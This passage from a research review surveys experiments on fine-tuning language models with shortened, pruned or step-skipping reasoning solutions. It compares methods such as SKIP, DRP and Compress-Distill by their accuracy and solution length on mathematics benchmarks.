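| 4 | 75.69% | 56.44% | 63.97% |
| 5 | 78.43% | 60.44% | 61.55% |

The third-round model's drop on the 225 longer test problems was probably mostly chance, though mixed data may have done slight harm. The model got 20 more wrong than the complete-only model, a drop of about 9 points, while a score on 225 problems has a sampling error of about 3 points. But accuracy on the 1,238 other long problems didn't fall in that round, and the fifth-round model got only two more of the 225 wrong than the complete-only model. With both sets combined, the complete-only model scored 63.0%, the third-round model 61.9% and the fifth-round model 61.4%, each with a sampling error of about 1.3 points.

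The model also hardly learned to skip steps. On familiar problems, its average number of steps fell by 4%, from 4.23 to 4.08, whereas Llama 2's fell by 24% in the algebra task. Liu and colleagues found that when the model did skip steps, its intermediate steps often contained errors. They think many of the problems need a complete chain of reasoning. Some of the faulty solutions may have passed the final-answer filter.

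This run is therefore evidence that the gains don't carry over to GSM8K. It included too little skipping to show whether heavier skipping would be safe.

### Who shortens the solutions

Later researchers have mostly shortened solutions to save money, and they count tokens instead of steps. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *SKIP*. (This is a different Lin from the one behind the GPT-2 arithmetic experiments.) Two use only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In C3oT, a stronger model shortens the solutions. In best-of-N, the model being trained writes concise solutions, and the researchers keep correct ones. SKIP starts with best-of-N and adds another stage of training.

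The table shows accuracy and average solution length for Llama 3.1 8B. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and the test uses 500 of them. Best-of-N and SKIP both use eight attempts per problem here.

| Training | MATH | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 480 | 85.5% | 240 |
| C3oT | 37.4% | 303 | 77.2% | 109 |
| Best-of-N | 45.1% | 374 | 83.4% | 127 |
| SKIP | 46.7% | 368 | 84.4% | 119 |

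C3oT lowered scores by about nine points on MATH and eight on GSM8K. Length alone can't explain this, because SKIP scored seven points higher on GSM8K with solutions only ten tokens longer. Lin and colleagues suggest that solutions from another model don't fit what the trained model knows and can do. That agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that the step-skipping solutions a model produces itself suit it best.

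In SKIP's second stage, the researchers look for the point at which the model has written enough to answer. After each sentence of a solution, they insert "The answer is" and let the model finish. In one example, a teacher with $100 buys calculators for $8, $16 and $48. Once the solution has listed the three prices, the model correctly gives the change as $28. After the sentence that gives the total cost, $72, it answers 72 instead, and one sentence later it answers 28 again.

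The researchers turn these attempts into pairs of a preferred and a rejected solution:

- If a short solution gives a wrong answer and a longer one gives the right answer, they prefer the longer one. These pairs teach the model that it needed the extra steps.
- If both give the right answer, they prefer the shorter one. These pairs teach the model that fewer steps were enough.

They also prefer a short correct solution to a longer wrong one, but such cases are rare. They train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred solutions more probable relative to rejected ones. The training acts only on the part where the two solutions differ, not on the opening they share.

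Training on pairs that favour shorter solutions quickly cut their length, but accuracy fell sharply. Lin and colleagues therefore use these pairs only when the model had answered wrongly earlier in the solution, which excludes problems so easy that the model needed no reasoning. When they dropped this condition for a version of SKIP with one attempt per problem, MATH accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.7%, while the length fell only from 398 to 381 tokens. They think the easy problems taught the model "lazy thinking habits". Raising the share of pairs that favour longer solutions made the reasoning longer and more accurate.

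This suggests a weakness in simply mixing complete and skipped solutions. A complete solution shows the model the steps, but not that leaving them out would have led to a wrong answer, which SKIP's pairs do show. However, Lin and colleagues didn't compare SKIP with a mixture like Liu and colleagues', so it is unclear how much the extra information helps.

The results also vary between models. With SKIP, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 47.2% to 43.8% on MATH, while Qwen3-14B rose from 70.6% to 81.2% and wrote a third as much. Some of Qwen's gain may come from formatting. The researchers scored answers by matching text, so training a model to end with "The answer is" could raise its score without improving its reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, text matching agreed with another model's judgement on only 87% of a sample of MATH answers.

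The out-of-distribution tests cover other subjects rather than harder mathematics. After SKIP training on MATH, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.8% to 70.8% on questions about dates and from 69.0% to 65.3% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require combining everyday facts. Best-of-N did slightly worse on both. Even the method that preserved accuracy on MATH reduced it on these tests.

### Removing repetition

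An editor can often shorten a reasoning model's solutions just by removing false starts and repeated checks. In *DRP*, Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GPT-4o divided each solution into steps that use one skill each, such as adding or applying a formula, and then kept, deleted, shortened or merged each step. They then fine-tuned the small model on up to 8,000 of the edited solutions.

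They also tried two simpler methods. In one, GPT-4o pruned the solutions without first dividing them into steps. In the other, GPT-4o wrote its own short solutions. AMC23 and AIME24 are sets of contest problems, and AIME24 is harder.

| Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 92.4% | 31/40 | 15/30 |
| Own, pruned step by step | 94.1% | 93.0% | 33/40 | 15/30 |
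| Own, pruned without dividing | 91.0% | 88.6% | 29/40 | 13/30 |
| GPT-4o's own | 90.7% | 88.6% | 28/40 | 13/30 |

Step-by-step pruning shortened the model's output by 28% on MATH500 and 43% on AIME24 without lowering accuracy. Jiang and colleagues count all three harder tests as out-of-distribution, but many of their training problems come from the same MATH collection as MATH500. The contests are better tests of harder problems. The pruned solutions made little difference to accuracy on them, and a gain of two correct answers out of 40 could easily be chance.

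Training on GPT-4o's own solutions lowered accuracy on MATH500 by nearly four points. Jiang and colleagues say that such solutions often omit critical steps, which fits their average length of 186 tokens, compared with 330 for the pruned ones. But they didn't restore the missing steps to see whether accuracy recovered. The model trained on GPT-4o's shorter solutions averaged 2,152 tokens on MATH500, compared with 1,781 for the one trained on pruned solutions, so it evidently hadn't just learned to write less.

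Another way to improve the training set is to leave out whole solutions. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports that accuracy improved across its benchmarks when the solutions that switched direction most often were removed. This shrinks the training set without removing steps from the remaining solutions.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, tried to separate the amount of shortening from the way it is done. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite solutions to similar lengths at four levels of change:

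1. remove surplus words but keep every step in order
2. delete or rephrase whole steps
3. fuse several steps into new statements
4. replace the solution with a fixed template.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version. Mathematical accuracy fell with each level of rewriting, but on general knowledge tests, models trained on the heavier rewriting did at least as well as those trained on the lighter kind. Fusing steps is the closest of the four to Liu and colleagues' merged steps, so merging may not be harmless outside artificial tasks.

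More could be pruned from long solutions than from short ones without harm. Lyu and colleagues conclude that long solutions repeat their essential reasoning in several places, so a deleted step usually still appears elsewhere in another form. Long solutions also contain more remarks such as "let me check", which made up 30% of their steps but under 1% of the steps in short solutions. These remarks don't seem to explain the difference, because deleting them worked no better than pruning methods that didn't target them. Deleting numbers and operators was clearly harmful, and most of the difference between methods for pruning single tokens disappeared once the researchers kept those symbols.

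### Removing needed steps

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, show more directly what happens when needed steps are missing. They collected about 283,000 correct solutions in mathematics, science, medicine and commonsense reasoning from Qwen3.5-397B, a large reasoning model. A smaller model, Ministral-14B, rewrote each solution to about 9% of its original length on average. For comparison, they also cut off the original reasoning at the length of the rewritten version and kept the correct answer at the end. The two versions have the same number of tokens, but the cut-off version jumps from an early part of the reasoning straight to the answer.

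The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and two other sets of mathematics problems, all similar to the training problems.

| Model trained | Full solutions | Rewritten | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 68.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4% | 89.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.6% | 87.8% | 45.3% |

Cutting solutions off lowered accuracy by 28 to 43 points compared with rewriting them to the same length. The drop was mostly limited to mathematics. Across all subjects, Qwen3.5-9B scored 83.0% with cut-off solutions and 81.7% with rewritten ones, probably because many of the other questions test knowledge more than calculation.

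Training on the rewritten solutions also gave worse results than training on the full ones, except with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was an exception because, after training on full solutions, 6% of its answers reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its longest answers tended to be in mathematics. When the full solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, which writes about half as much, Llama scored 81.2% with full solutions and 67.1% with rewritten ones. Shortening solutions can therefore appear to improve reasoning when it only helps a model finish within the limit.

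The loss from rewriting could come from errors that Ministral introduced. Griot and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare each rewritten solution with the original, and it rated 98% of them faithful. On GSM8K, however, it rated about one in seven rewritten solutions as not supporting the correct answer on their own. A solution can omit information the reader needs even if everything it states is true. Most of the mathematics training data came from another set, where such solutions were much rarer, so they probably explain only part of the loss.

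None of these losses shows that a model learned a shortcut, because they appeared on problems like those in training. Griot and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests, like those for SKIP, cover other subjects, so they could miss a shortcut that fails only on harder mathematics.

### Solutions written with the answer in view

A solution can also be too polished, because someone who already knows the answer can leave out the doubts and checks needed to find it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write two sets of 800 correct solutions. For one set they gave the model only the problem, and for the other they also gave it a correct solution. They then fine-tuned the same model on each set.

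| Training solutions | Average length | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.2% | 89.1% | 54.8% | 37.9% |
| Written without help | 12,000 tokens | 90.9% | 87.7% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Written with a solution in view | 2,000 tokens | 65.5% | 57.0% | 20.2% | 12.7% |

The model being trained had written all the training solutions, and every one reached the right answer. Training on the second set still lowered the model's score by 27 points on MATH500 and 35 on AIME24. So solutions can be bad training data even when the model wrote them itself and their final answers are correct.

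Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to missing expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". In a separate comparison on 100 problems, the model used such words about 14 times per thousand tokens without help, but only about five times when given a solution. The researchers argue that these words help a model detect a mistake. However, the two training sets also differ sixfold in length, so this experiment can't separate the effect of removing these words from that of removing other text.

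Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on much shorter solutions without reducing its accuracy, which makes the explanation less certain. They instructed GPT-4o to remove redundant steps from those solutions, so it probably removed many expressions of doubt as well. One important difference is that the model had originally found those solutions without seeing the answer. Also, many of the training problems were school exercises, which need little searching. After training, the model still wrote about 5,000 tokens per AIME24 problem, enough to try more than one approach. Lyu and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on shortened versions of long solutions kept writing at length.

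Kim and colleagues also tested self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra information. The model writes its own attempt y at problem x, and training minimises

Σₜ KL(P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where c is the extra information and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This pulls the model's next-token probabilities towards those of the copy that has seen c. In one experiment, c was the final write-up of a correct solution without the reasoning before it. On training problems, Qwen3-8B did about as well with this method as with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Matsutani and colleagues used. On AIME24, its accuracy declined as self-distillation continued, while the GRPO model's stayed roughly stable.

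A shortcut would produce a similar pattern, with good results on familiar problems and worse results on harder ones. But the training here was not SFT on skipped solutions, and nobody has identified a faulty rule inside the model. The model may just have learned to commit to an approach too early.

### Training time, data quality and model strength

Some apparent failures disappear with longer training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without any post-training, on 20,480 long mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved on mathematics but gained little on several other tests and got worse on some. When they trained for eight passes, accuracy on coding, science and instruction-following often fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Answers grew longer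 as accuracy fell and shorter as it recovered.

Repeating solutions helped more than adding new ones when the number of updates was fixed. Eight passes through about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME24, compared with 48.0% for one pass through all 20,480. The deletion experiment in *Mind the Gap* was short, so more training might have changed its result, although extra passes mostly didn't help Liu and colleagues' models trained only on complete solutions.

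Longer training doesn't seem to make up for poor data. Ren and colleagues trained models on the same questions with human solutions from NuminaMath, which are short, vary in quality and sometimes skip steps (the thought leaps that *Mind the Gap* tried to fill). The fairest comparison is with short step-by-step solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote after its long reasoning, with that reasoning removed. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

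| Model | Before training | Qwen3-32B's short solutions | NuminaMath's human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 77.8% | 82.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.8% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Base | 53.7% | 57.9% | 45.7% |

Training on the human solutions made all three models worse, and they recovered little or not at all with further training. Missing steps are one possible cause, but the human solutions also differ from Qwen3-32B's in style and accuracy. The researchers had checked the final answers in Qwen3-32B's solutions, which removed a source of error from that set.

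The weakest of the three models lost the most, although it has the most parameters. That fits the idea that a capable model can fill gaps that a weaker one can't, which *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* also supports. In Griot and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen3.5-0.8B lost 11.5 points when rewritten solutions replaced full ones, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 5.9. However, the larger model had fewer points to lose, and its error rate more than doubled, so the shortening still harmed it.

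Weak models don't always learn well from complete reasoning either. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same long solutions. The largest improved broadly, while the smallest gained little or got worse and kept writing very long answers. It seemed to copy the length of the solutions without learning how to use the reasoning in them. Jiang and colleagues found that pruning helped their smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model most, raising its GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 83.4%. A weak model may therefore do best with solutions that show every necessary step but leave out unnecessary ones.

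### Newer and larger models

The most recent work, including *SKIP*, *Compress-Distill* and *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (November 2026), focuses mainly on making compression more efficient. The last of these reuses patterns across groups of similar solutions instead of compressing each one separately. Its effect on MATH-500 accuracy depended on how the text was shortened. Compared with separate compression, it scored 3.2 points higher in one test that deleted text and 3.6 points lower in one that rewrote it.

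These studies mostly fine-tune models of 20 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The larger models can probably do more operations internally, so some skipped steps that hurt an 8-billion-parameter model may not hurt them. The usual tests would also be too easy to show much difference, since even Qwen3.5-9B got more than 95% of Griot and colleagues' mathematics problems right. A useful experiment on a current large model would need problems that the model often gets wrong, and would have to compare training on full solutions, shortened solutions and a mixture of both.
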